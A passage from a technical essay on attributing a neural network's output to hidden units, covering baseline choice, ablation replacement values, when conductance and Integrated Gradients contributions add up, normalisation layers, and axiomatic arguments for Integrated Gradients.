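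Using zero in every layer does not solve the problem either. If a ReLU unit has a bias of 1, it outputs 1 when all its inputs are zero, and a sigmoid (a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1) outputs 0.5. The baselines fit together if the analyst chooses a reference state at one point, such as the network's input, and runs the network forward to compute the baselines for later layers. The analyst can also start from the mean of one layer, but the baselines for later layers will then not be their means. In the example, a baseline of $z = 1$ gives $h = 1$.

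Suzuki and colleagues compared baselines in BERT by dividing each transformer layer into an attention stage and an MLP stage. They calculated contributions for each stage, multiplied them, and checked whether the result matched the contributions calculated for the whole layer at once. For the MLP baseline, they used either zero or the attention stage's output at its own baseline. Both were among the best choices, but the MLP baseline made little difference, and the attention baseline mattered far more.

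This does not show that mismatched baselines are harmless, because Suzuki and colleagues rescaled the contributions in each stage to sum to 1 before comparing them. The rescaling removes any difference between totals. In the ReLU example, $h$ and $z$ would both get a share of 1, and the gap between 20 and 30 would disappear.

### A matched input

A matched input differs from the actual one in a single controlled way, as in attribution patching. The contributions measure the effect of that difference. If the two prompts differ only in a name, a unit that signals that the next word should be a name may be equally active for both. If so, its contribution is zero, even though the model could not answer without it.

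*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that suitable pairs can be difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks. The replacement activation also depends on the original prompt, so it may still carry information the experimenter meant to remove.

Where good pairs exist, they provide a scale for judging the other baselines. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. Let $a$ be a unit's activation for one statement and $a'$ its activation for the other. Their midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ gives what Ahmad and colleagues call a dose:

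$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged, a dose of −1 replaces it with the activation from the other statement, and a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, where it no longer favours either answer.

Suppose the activation is 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the unit to zero puts it 4 below the midpoint. On the true statement, this multiplies the unit's deviation from the midpoint by −4, taking it well past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, the deviation is multiplied by 4, so the unit's signal for "false" becomes four times as strong, even though the experimenter meant to remove it. Setting the unit to zero removes the signal only if the midpoint is zero.

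If the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, its mean is roughly neutral on average, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair. If the mean is 4 and a unit's activations for a pair are 6.1 and 5.9, replacing 6.1 with 4 is a dose of −20. Doses are largest for pairs whose activations differ only slightly. Ahmad and colleagues found such variation between pairs in the few neurons that carried most of each model's true-or-false signal. The formula applies to any matched pair for which the unit's two activations differ.

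### Averaging over many baselines

An analyst can also calculate the contributions with more than one baseline and average them. Lundstrom and colleagues describe two ways of doing this for images. A TensorFlow tutorial averages the results for a black and a white image, so that neither black nor white pixels automatically get a contribution of zero. Erion and colleagues used training images as baselines because they considered such artificial images too unlike the training data.

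Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness then takes a new form. If $X'$ is a randomly chosen baseline input, the average attributions sum to

$$y(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[y(X')],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over baselines. The same total holds for the average conductances in a hidden layer that carries all the information from the input to the target, whichever layer it is. In the ReLU example, both inputs can serve as baselines for the second one. Measured from the first input, the contribution of $z$ is 40, and measured from the second it is 0, so the average is 20. The contribution of $h$ has the same average. The mismatch disappears because the analyst averages the contributions instead of the activations.

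The average can hide large effects that cancel. The unit from the start of this section has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3. If half the baselines give it an activation of 0 and the other half an activation of 4, its contributions are 6 and −6, which average to 0, the same as for a unit that has no effect on the output.

The result also depends on the collection of baselines. A unit that detects feathers may contribute a lot to the label "blackbird" when the baselines are photographs of all kinds, but very little when they are photographs of other birds. Using more baselines also takes more computation, since 50 baselines with ten steps each require 500 backward passes.

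*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) applies the same averaging to the Shapley value. That method takes some features from the actual input and the rest from a baseline. When the features are hidden units, the combination may be one that no input produces, even if every baseline comes from a real photograph.

### Replacement values in ablation

Ablation also needs a baseline value to replace the unit's activation, and Li and Janson distinguish two ways this replacement can harm the model's performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value conveys false information. The value may make the input look like a different one, or be inconsistent with the remaining units' activations in a way that never happened in training.

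To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage on average over a dataset. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better. Even if the replacement is drawn at random, its expected damage is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

In a test on GPT-2 small, the prompts required the model to pick the right one of two names. For the median component, replacing its activation with the best constant, meaning the one that did the least damage, did only 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero. It did 33 percent as much damage as using the mean and 18 percent as much as using an activation from a randomly chosen prompt. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement.

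The constant that changes the network's output least when it replaces a unit's activation could also serve as a baseline, but only if the analyst finds it from many inputs. For a single input, that constant is the unit's actual activation, so every contribution would be zero.

Studies that use ablation to check contributions do not always use the same reference for the ablation as for the contributions. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for conductance, but they ablated filters by setting them to zero, using a bias of minus infinity. Lundstrom and colleagues also combined a black image baseline with ablation to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues used the black image for both, replacing each ablated unit's activation with its value for that image.

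Setting a hidden unit to zero differs from returning it to its baseline activation if the unit is active when the image is black. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for a photograph and 2 for the black image, and its weight on the target is 3. Its conductance is 3 × (5 − 2) = 9, and returning its activation to 2 lowers the target by exactly 9. Setting it to zero lowers the target by 15, so the conductance appears to be wrong by 6, although the target is linear and both calculations are exact.

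## Completeness: when contributions add up and when they do not

A complete set of contributions sums to the target's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, so the required total also depends on the baseline. Conductance and straight-line hidden IG contributions sum to this total only under certain conditions, which common parts of modern networks violate. ActGrad contributions sum to it only in special cases.

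### The proof and its premises

Let $h(\alpha)$ be the list of hidden activations at point $\alpha$ of a path, with $h(0) = h'$ and $h(1) = h$. If the target depends on the input only through these units, it equals $G(h(\alpha))$ everywhere on the path. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,G(h(\alpha)) = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

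$$G(h) - G(h') = \sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Each integral on the right is one unit's contribution. The equation is the gradient theorem, which Lundstrom and colleagues use to show that attributions to the input are complete along any path. They require only that the path is continuous and piecewise smooth, and that the derivatives exist at almost every point on it. Completeness therefore holds even if activations rise and fall along the path or the path crosses isolated kinks in a ReLU network. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that conductance is also complete, by dividing the attributions to the input among the hidden units.

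The proof has three premises:

- The units form a cut, meaning that every route from input to output crosses the set exactly once.
- All the units move together along one path, from the baseline state to the actual state.
- The software computes the integral accurately.

If all three hold, conductance gives the same total for every cut in the network, so an analyst can check one layer against another.

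The contributions sum to the change in the target between the baseline and the input. Melander and colleagues write in their main text that contributions "sum to the scalar output target", but they give the correct difference in their supplement. The target equals its change only if it is zero at the baseline, and there is no reason to expect that of a logit. For example, suppose that the target is entropy and that a classifier spreads its prediction evenly over 1,000 labels for a black image, which gives an entropy of about 10 bits. If the entropy for a photograph is 1 bit, the contributions sum to about −9 bits, although the target is 1 bit.

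### Routes around the layer

Skip connections break the first premise. Suppose that the residual stream at the start of a transformer block carries a single number $r$, which rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the actual input. The block's MLP has one unit, $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - 1)$, and the target is

$$y = r + 3u .$$

The target rises from 0 to 5. The MLP unit rises from 0 to 1 with a gradient of 3, so its conductance is 3. The remaining 2 comes through the skip connection, which has a gradient of 1. If we count that connection as part of the layer, the contributions add up to the full change, $2 + 3 = 5$.

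When software computes the gradient with respect to $r$, it returns the total derivative, which covers both the skip connection and the MLP. This derivative is 1 until $r$ reaches 1, and 4 after that, so $r$ gets a contribution of 5. Adding the MLP's 3 gives 8, because the route through the MLP is counted twice. To avoid this, the skip connection needs a separate copy of $r$ that does not feed the MLP.

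An incomplete sum also doesn't measure the effect of removing the layer. If the target is $(r + 3u)^2$ and rises from 0 to 25, conductance attributes 18 of that increase to the MLP unit $u$ and 7 to the skip connection $r$. But setting $u$ to zero lowers the target to $2^2 = 4$, a fall of 21. Straight-line hidden IG, as Captum implements it, gives $u$ exactly 21 because it holds $r$ at its actual value while moving $u$ from 0 to 1. Its scores therefore add up to the effect of resetting the layer alone, rather than the effect of changing the input.

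Melander and colleagues ran into this problem in ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. In each block they measured contributions for the attention units, for the MLP units and for the residual stream after the block had added its results. Only the residual stream is a cut, and they acknowledge that the other two sets of contributions are incomplete. Ablating either of these sets in a single block lowered performance by only about 10 percent. This drop does not measure the layer's share of the target, because a layer can add a lot to the top label's score without changing which label ranks first.

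Convolutional networks can have the same problem. ResNet-50 also has skip connections, so the output of a whole block is a cut, but the filters inside the block are not. In a transformer, a cut must also include every token position, because attention moves information between positions. In the middle layers of a language model, the residual stream at the last token alone is not a cut, even if the model computes its prediction from that position at the end.

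### Broken paths

The second premise fails if each unit follows its own path, as in single-unit ablation, or if the path starts in the wrong place. For example, if a program records the hidden activations at every point of the input path except the baseline, the path starts one step late, and the contributions leave out the change in the target over that step. In Inception, this would be the most important step, because the hidden layers change most while the picture is still dark.

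Mixing two baselines has a similar effect. With the copied-token baseline of Suzuki and colleagues, described in the previous section, the chosen token's contribution to itself is always zero, so by completeness the other tokens already account for the entire change. One of their methods fills in the chosen token's contribution by borrowing from a zero baseline:

$$\text{filled-in value} = \text{self (zero)} \times \frac{\text{sum of others (copied token)}}{\text{sum of others (zero)}} .$$

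Suppose the other tokens' scores sum to 6 with the copied-token baseline and 3 with the zero baseline, and the chosen token contributes 2 with the zero baseline. The filled-in value is then 4, and the scores sum to 10, although the change was 6. The filled-in value may still be a reasonable estimate of how much of itself a token keeps, but the scores no longer add up to the change from any single baseline.

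### Adding up several layers

A contribution is a share of what passes through one cut, so contributions from different cuts can't be added together. In a chain with one unit in each layer, every unit's conductance equals the whole change in the output. In general, the contributions from $L$ complete layers sum to $L$ times that change.

Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for important filters across nine layers of Inception, which together have 5,484 filters. If each layer is complete, the conductances across all nine sum to nine times the change in the logit. They report that 5 to 10 filters with high conductance account for the classification of an image. Ablation has to support that claim, because the conductances of filters in different layers may overlap. If one filter feeds another, both of their conductances can include the same signal.

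A subtler version of this mistake is easy to make in transformers, because each block adds its result to the same residual stream. Suppose the stream starts at $r = 1$. The first block adds $u_1 = r = 1$, which makes the stream 2, and the second block adds $u_2 = r + u_1 = 2, $ so the target is $y = 4$. All of these values are zero at the baseline. The terms $r$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ sum to $y$. But the ordinary gradient for $u_1$ is 2, since it includes the effect of $u_1$ on the second block, and the gradients for $r$ and $u_2$ are 4 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 4 for $r$, 2 for $u_1$ and 2 for $u_2$, a total of 8. To get a total of 4, the analyst has to count only each term's direct effect on the output.

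### What ActGrad scores add up to

ActGrad uses the gradient at one point, so the gradient theorem does not apply to it. With a zero baseline, however, its sum has a simple meaning. It is the rate at which the target changes when all the hidden activations grow in proportion. Suppose that multiplying the activations by $k$ multiplies the target by $k^p$:

$$G(kh) = k^p\,G(h).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and then setting $k = 1$ gives

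$$\sum_j h_j\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j} = p\,G(h).$$

The ActGrad scores therefore sum to $p$ times the target. A ReLU network without biases has $p = 1$, because doubling all its inputs doubles its output, so the scores sum to the target itself. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove this for the input layer in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, and *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) also concludes that attributions to the input fully decompose a class score in such a network. The argument does not require the inputs to be pixels, so it also holds for a hidden layer if the later layers have no biases.

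The product network, with $y = h_1 h_2$, has $p = 2$. Its ActGrad scores were 1 and 1, which add up to twice the target. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that the sum doubles in a similar way whenever a network multiplies two branches that would each have the correct sum on their own. Many language models multiply two branches this way in their MLPs.

Attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the same tokens. An attention head outputs a weighted average of token vectors, with weights that depend on matching scores computed from those vectors. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found what this does to the sum of activation times gradient over a head's inputs. When both the vectors and the matching scores average zero under the attention weights, the sum equals the sum over the head's outputs plus

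$$2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_j},$$

where $x$ stands for the token vectors, $q$ for their matching scores and $o_j$ for the head's output at position $j$. The extra term can be positive or negative. It is unlikely to be zero, since a matching score is itself a function of the vector.

Biases need another correction. Srinivas and Fleuret treat every bias as an extra input to a ReLU network, so that the whole network scales in proportion again. Applying their result to the part of the network after a hidden layer gives

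$$\sum_j h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j} = y - \sum_b b\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial b},$$

where the second sum covers only the biases that come after the layer. Earlier biases have already had their effect on $h$.

This formula explains the two errors in the section on activation times gradient. The saturating target $\min(h, 1)$ equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h)$. At $h = 2$ the ReLU is inactive, so ActGrad is zero and the outer constant of 1 accounts for the whole output. For the threshold target $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$ at $h = 1.1$, ActGrad is 1.1 and the bias contributes −1, which sum to the correct output of 0.1. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the saturated case and prefer to credit the biases, because the scores then do not depend on a choice of baseline. However, this leaves part of the output unassigned to any unit in the layer being studied.

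The bias term can be large. At the last layer before a linear classifier, it is only the bias of the chosen label. Earlier layers have many more biases after them, including implicit ones from batch normalisation, which at test time subtracts a stored average and divides by a stored spread. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, so the ActGrad scores in its earlier layers may add up to a total far from the logit.

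Smooth activation functions also create implicit biases. SiLU, for example, multiplies a number by its sigmoid. At an input of 1, its output is 0.731, but Mehri and colleagues calculate that input times gradient is 0.928. The tangent line at that point has an intercept of −0.197, which acts as the bias.

### Normalisation layers

Transformers normalise the residual stream before they read from it. LayerNorm turns a vector $r$ into

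$$n_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's elements, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow. RMSNorm, a simpler version, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. In both, doubling the whole vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so $p$ is about 0. The zero-baseline ActGrad scores for the residual stream just before the final normalisation must therefore sum to about zero, whatever the logit.

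Ali and colleagues give the exact relation for LayerNorm:

$$\sum_i r_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial r_i} = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon + \sigma^2}\right)\sum_i n_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial n_i}.$$

If the variance is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, only one part in 100,000 of the total survives the step back through the normalisation.

The individual scores don't vanish, though. Take a stream of two units, $r = (1, 1)$, that passes through RMSNorm, and let the target be the first normalised value:

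$$y = \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{(r_1^2 + r_2^2)/2 + \varepsilon}} \approx 1 .$$

The ActGrad scores are 0.5 for $r_1$ and −0.5 for $r_2$. The second unit has no weight on the target $y$, but it lowers $y$ by making the divisor larger. Setting it to zero raises $y$ by 0.41, so its score is a fair estimate of its effect. But the two scores sum to zero, and this total is useless as a measure of the output.

Whether the scores cancel depends on where a transformer applies normalisation. BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each component, so the scores cancel before every normalisation. Most recent language models normalise only the copy of the stream that each component takes as input. Doubling the stream in the middle of such a model changes the balance between what it already contains and what later blocks add, so the scores there need not cancel.

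Integrating from zero ought to solve the problem, because the gradient theorem still holds. In practice the integral is very hard to compute. Along the straight line from zero to a vector whose mean square is 1, RMSNorm multiplies the final direction by

$$n(a) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + 0.00001}},$$

where $a$ runs from 0 to 1. This function passes 0.95 before $a$ reaches 0.01 and is almost flat from there on. With ten equal steps, the first gradient after the baseline is at $a = 0.1$, where 99.95 percent of the rise is already over. The following calculation shows how much of the change each rule recovers:

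| Equal steps | Gradient at the end of each step | Average of the gradients at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,581% |
| 100 | 11% | 169% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |

Averaging the gradients at the two ends corrected the total for the product network, but here it gives a total that is far too large, because the gradient at zero is 316 and the rule applies half of it to the whole first step. Taking smaller steps near zero would help more than taking more steps of equal size.

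Mehri and colleagues measured how far input attributions were from adding up in seven vision transformers, using 100 ImageNet images. For gradient times input, the sum missed the model's output by 8.3 on average. For Integrated Gradients with 50 steps from a zero baseline, the sum missed the change in output from the baseline by 6.2. They prove that this instability is unavoidable for a fixed number of steps. Like Ali and colleagues, they make the attributions add up by treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass, which changes what the gradient measures.

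*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether normalisation explains the errors of attribution patching, a gradient method, by comparing it with exact patching in three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, one fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, and one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The tests covered the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to do badly. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate, so other nonlinear parts of the network probably cause most of the error. Attribution patching does not have the zero-sum problem, because it takes its baseline from a second prompt.

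### Totals that do not survive aggregation

Contributions from units in the same cut can be added together. Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the conductances of all the units in each filter, and the filters' totals still sum to the change in the target. Contributions can also be averaged over images, since the average contributions sum to the average change in the target.

Contributions may no longer add up to the total if the negative ones are discarded. If three channels contribute 5, −4 and 2, the total is 3, but the positive contributions sum to 7. Melander and colleagues kept only positive contributions when they looked for groups of channels that act together, because they wanted to know what drives the target up. The result also depends on whether negative values are discarded before or after summing. If a channel contributes 5 at one position and −4 at another, summing first gives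 1, while discarding the negative value first gives 5. Melander and colleagues' general formula for channels sums first, but for the vision transformer they separated the signs before summing over tokens. Separating the signs first picks out channels that have strong effects in both directions, even if their net effect is small.

Some researchers summarise a unit over a dataset by taking the root mean square of its contributions, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. This also breaks the sum:

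| | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Second input | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Root mean square | 3 | 3.6 | 6.6 |

The mean has the correct total but makes the first unit look as if it does nothing. The root mean square shows that both units matter, but its total has no meaning. An analyst can still use its values to rank units, but not as percentages of the output.

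Heat maps often lose completeness in the same way. Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition into input and bias terms is exact, but to draw it they take absolute values and rescale each channel's map to run from 0 to 1 before adding the maps. The resulting picture may show the right regions, but its pixel values no longer sum to the score.

### A correct total with questionable shares

Completeness constrains only the sum. A method that gave the whole change to one unit chosen at random would be complete, and any scores with a nonzero sum become complete if the analyst rescales them. Even a principled method can divide a correct total in surprising ways. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example for Integrated Gradients with a function of two variables. The function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

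| Input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The attributions add up to the correct total at all three inputs. All three lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but $x_2$ gets more credit at the first input and equal credit at the second. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive. It can be defended, because $x_2$ contributed more to the output while both variables were rising to 1. Completeness cannot settle the disagreement because it does not specify which part of the path should count.

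The two-unit normalisation example is harder to defend. Its straight-line integrals have an exact solution, so the error from using too few steps plays no part:

| Score | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in $y$ when the unit is set to zero | 1 | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| ActGrad | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Straight-line hidden IG, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ | 3.72 | −2.72 | 1 |
| Straight-line hidden IG, $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ | 4.30 | −3.30 | 1 |

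Only the scores in the last two rows are complete, and they differ most from the effects of ablation. Near zero the gradients are very large and have opposite signs, so the two scores grow in opposite directions while their sum stays at 1. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller changes the output by less than one part in 100,000 but changes each unit's score by more than half of the output.

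## Do the axioms single out one method?

Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how a method divides it. Sundararajan and colleagues combined completeness with other requirements, called axioms, and claimed that only Integrated Gradients satisfies them all. Their argument was about a network's inputs. To apply it to a hidden layer, we treat the layer's activations as the inputs of $G$, the part of the network after the layer.

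### The argument and its premises

The first four premises are meant to leave only path methods, which add up gradient times step along some path from the baseline to the actual state:

1. **Implementation invariance.** If two networks compute the same function, their attributions are the same, however the networks are built.
2. **Linearity.** If the target is a weighted sum of two functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each function.
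3. **Insensitivity to irrelevant variables.** A variable that never affects the target gets zero.
4. **Completeness.** The attributions sum to the change in the target.

A fifth premise, symmetry, is meant to pick one path. It requires two variables to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the target and they have equal baseline values and equal actual values.

In the product network, $y = h_1 h_2$, for example, the earlier scores of 0 and 1, from raising $h_1$ before $h_2$, satisfy the first four premises but violate symmetry. The straight line gives each unit a score of 0.5, and these scores satisfy all five premises.

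### From shared costs to networks

The formula is much older than its use on networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace it to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, whose 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* gave economists a way to share a joint cost. Suppose two firms build a pipeline together, and its cost in dollars is 100 times the square root of the total flow. One firm needs 1 unit of flow and the other needs 3, so the pipeline costs \$200. The Aumann–Shapley method, which is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, scales both demands up from zero in proportion and averages the cost per unit of a little extra flow along the way. The average is \$50 per unit, so the firms pay \$50 and \$150.

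In 2004 the economist Eric Friedman proved that cost-sharing methods with properties like the first four premises are path methods or weighted averages of them. All the paths are monotone, so no demand rises and then falls. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on this result for the first half of their argument.

Lundstrom and colleagues objected that Friedman's theorem makes two assumptions that suit cost sharing but not neural networks, namely that a larger demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall when an activation rises, and a useful attribution method must be able to give negative scores.

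Without these assumptions, the first four premises admit some odd methods. The counterexample from Lundstrom and colleagues gives the two variables in the product $x_1 x_2$ scores of 1 and −1. These scores come from a path that goes once around the unit square, from $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and back. $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1 and falls while $x_2$ is 0, so its score is 1. $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ is 0 and falls while $x_1$ is 1, so its score is −1. Adding this loop to any other path moves credit from $x_2$ to $x_1$ without changing the total.

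A method can even satisfy the four premises without following a path. Start with the scores from the straight line, and then move this amount of credit from $h_2$ to $h_1$:

$$(h_1 - h'_1)(h_2 - h'_2)\left.\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial h_1\,\partial h_2}\right|_{h'} .$$

The total stays the same. The amount depends only on the function $G$, is linear in $G$, and is zero if either unit is irrelevant. For the product network the amount is 1, so the scores change from 0.5 each to 1.5 and −0.5. No path reproduces this rule for every target, because path methods use only first derivatives.

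### The repair

Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap with a new axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving any variable from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the target, whatever values the other variables take between their own baseline and actual values. The product network meets this condition because raising either unit between 0 and 1 never lowers the product, so the score of −0.5 breaks the axiom.

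They replaced Friedman's assumptions with this axiom and proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, insensitivity and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. They define an attribution method as acting on a function, not on a particular network, so every method automatically satisfies implementation invariance. The proof covers functions that equal their Taylor series near every point. A second theorem extends the result to ReLU networks wherever the attributions exist. They do not exist, for example, for the target $\max(h_1, h_2)$ on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, because the target has a kink at every point of the line and neither derivative is defined there.

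The repaired theorem still leaves infinitely many methods, and symmetry does not reduce them to one. Averaging the scores from "$h_1$ first" and "$h_2$ first" also gives each unit of the product network 0.5. Even among methods that use a single path, Lerma and Lucas found in 2021 that symmetry is too weak to single out the straight line, because it only applies to variables that share both a baseline value and an actual value. For example, a rule can move each variable from 0 to its actual value $d$ by setting it to $d\,t^{2/d}$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. This rule satisfies symmetry because two variables with the same $d$ always move together. But if $h_1$ goes to 1 and $h_2$ goes to 2, the rule gives the curved path $(t^2, 2t)$. For $y = h_1 h_2$, this path gives scores of $4/3$ and $2/3$, while the straight line gives 1 and 1.

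Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out such paths with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If we measure $h_2$ in units twice as large, it goes from 0 to 1, the bent path becomes straight, and the scores change to 1 and 1, so the rule violates affine scale invariance. Any state in which every variable differs from its baseline can be rescaled so that all the variables go from 0 to 1. Affine scale invariance then requires the path to have the same shape in every case, and symmetry requires that shape to be a straight line. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only method based on a single monotone path that satisfies both axioms.

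They also prove uniqueness in three other ways, each of which needs a less familiar axiom:

- Proportionality applies when the target depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero. Each variable must then get credit in proportion to its value, as the firms did in the pipeline example.
- Symmetric monotonicity compares two variables. If the target is everywhere at least as sensitive to the first as to the second, the first must get at least as much credit per unit of change.
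- The last approach fixes the attributions for products of powers. With a zero baseline, $x_1^{100} x_2$ must give $x_1$ a hundred times the credit of $x_2$. The attributions for other smooth functions must then follow from their Taylor approximations.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for shared costs than for networks. They think these axioms describe the situations in which Integrated Gradients is preferable, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

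### Conductance falls outside the theorem

The repaired theorem covers straight-line hidden IG but not conductance, whose path through the hidden layer need not be monotone. In an earlier example with the target $h_1 h_2$, a unit that rose and then fell back to 0 had a conductance of −0.25. This violates non-decreasing positivity because the product is always zero between the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the final state $(1, 0)$, so it never decreases and no score should be negative.

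Conductance can fail other axioms even when every activation only rises. In the product network, the two units are interchangeable in $G$ and both go from 0 to 1, but their conductances are 0.25 and 0.75, which violates symmetry. If the target is $(h_1 + h_2)^2$ instead, the conductances are 1.5 and 2.5, which violates proportionality.

A defender of conductance can reply that the two units are interchangeable only in the later part of the network. In the whole network they behave differently, since $h_2$ stays at zero until the input reaches 0.5, and conductance is meant to reflect that. This is a reasonable defence, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the axioms justify conductance at the hidden layer. The axioms justify the attributions to the input, but the uniqueness theorems do not cover the further choice to divide those attributions among hidden units using the chain rule.

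### An axiom about coordinates

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post from an AI safety organisation, proposes a different way to single out the straight line. The goal was to measure how strongly features in one layer affect features in the next. The post argues that a hidden layer has no obvious preferred axes, because its activations form a vector that we can describe in any coordinates. Its extra axiom, which is also the requirement behind the earlier argument about rotated axes, is that an axis pointing from the baseline to the actual activations must receive the whole attribution and every perpendicular axis must receive zero.

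A small example shows how conductance fails this test. Take the same two units, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 2x - 1)$, but let the target be $y = h_1^2$. At $x = 1$ the activation vector is $(1, 1)$. The rotated coordinates are

$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2},$$

so $u$ measures distance along $(1,1)$ and $v$ measures distance perpendicular to it. In these coordinates $y = (u + v)^2/2$, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is $u + v = \sqrt 2\,h_1$. The attribution to $v$ along the input path is

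$$\int \sqrt 2\,h_1\,dv = \int h_1\,(dh_1 - dh_2) = \int_0^1 x\,dx - \int_{0.5}^1 2x\,dx = 0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25 .$$

The $u$ direction gets 1.25, so the total is still 1. The perpendicular direction gets a negative score, although $v$ is zero at both ends, because $v$ rises while $h_1$ is small and falls while $h_1$ is large. On the straight line, $v$ stays at zero, so $v$ gets 0 and $u$ gets 1.

| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $u$, along $(1,1)$ | $v$, perpendicular |
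|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Straight-line hidden IG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two methods agree in the original coordinates, so the failure matters only to an analyst who cares about rotated directions. Rotated directions are a sensible concern for a transformer's residual stream, where there is little reason to prefer one set of axes. They are less of a concern for the output of a ReLU layer, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which is a reason to prefer the original axes.

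Apollo Research tries to prove that only the straight line satisfies the axiom. The proof sketch cites Friedman for the claim that the first four premises leave only averages of monotone path methods. It then uses a test function which, with two units and a baseline of zero, amounts to

$$y = u\,e^{-z v^2},$$

where $z$ is a positive constant. Since $v$ is zero at both ends, integration by parts gives the attribution to $v$ as

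$$\int (1 - e^{-z v^2})\,du .$$

If both units move monotonically towards their final values, $u$ keeps rising. The integral is therefore positive for every such path that leaves the straight line, so the scores from different paths can't cancel in an average. The sketch's justification for this last step is that monotone paths never give negative attributions. The step is sound for the test function, but the claim is false in general, because both units only rise in the example with $y = h_1^2$ and $v$ still gets −0.25.

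The objection from Lundstrom and colleagues undermines the proof's starting point. Friedman's theorem does not cover networks, and it does not cover the test function either, because $y$ falls as $v$ moves away from zero. This gap matters because the rule that moves credit from $h_2$ to $h_1$ satisfies the first four premises and passes the coordinate test. In the rotated coordinates, $v$ does not change between the baseline and the actual state, so the rule moves no credit. Adding non-decreasing positivity as a premise excludes this rule and restores the class of methods that the proof needs.

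For the proof to work, the axiom must also require that the attributions in both sets of coordinates come from the same curve. If the analyst may choose a new monotone path after rotating the axes, every monotone path method satisfies the axiom, because $v$ starts and ends at zero and so stays at zero along any monotone path. With the same-curve requirement and non-decreasing positivity, the argument singles out the straight line.

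### The rival claim of Shapley values

The Shapley value, a unit's average effect over all orders in which the units can be added, has its own uniqueness theorem. The theorem applies to games that assign a value to every coalition of players. For a hidden layer, the players are the units, and a coalition's value is the target when its units have their actual activations and the rest stay at their baselines.

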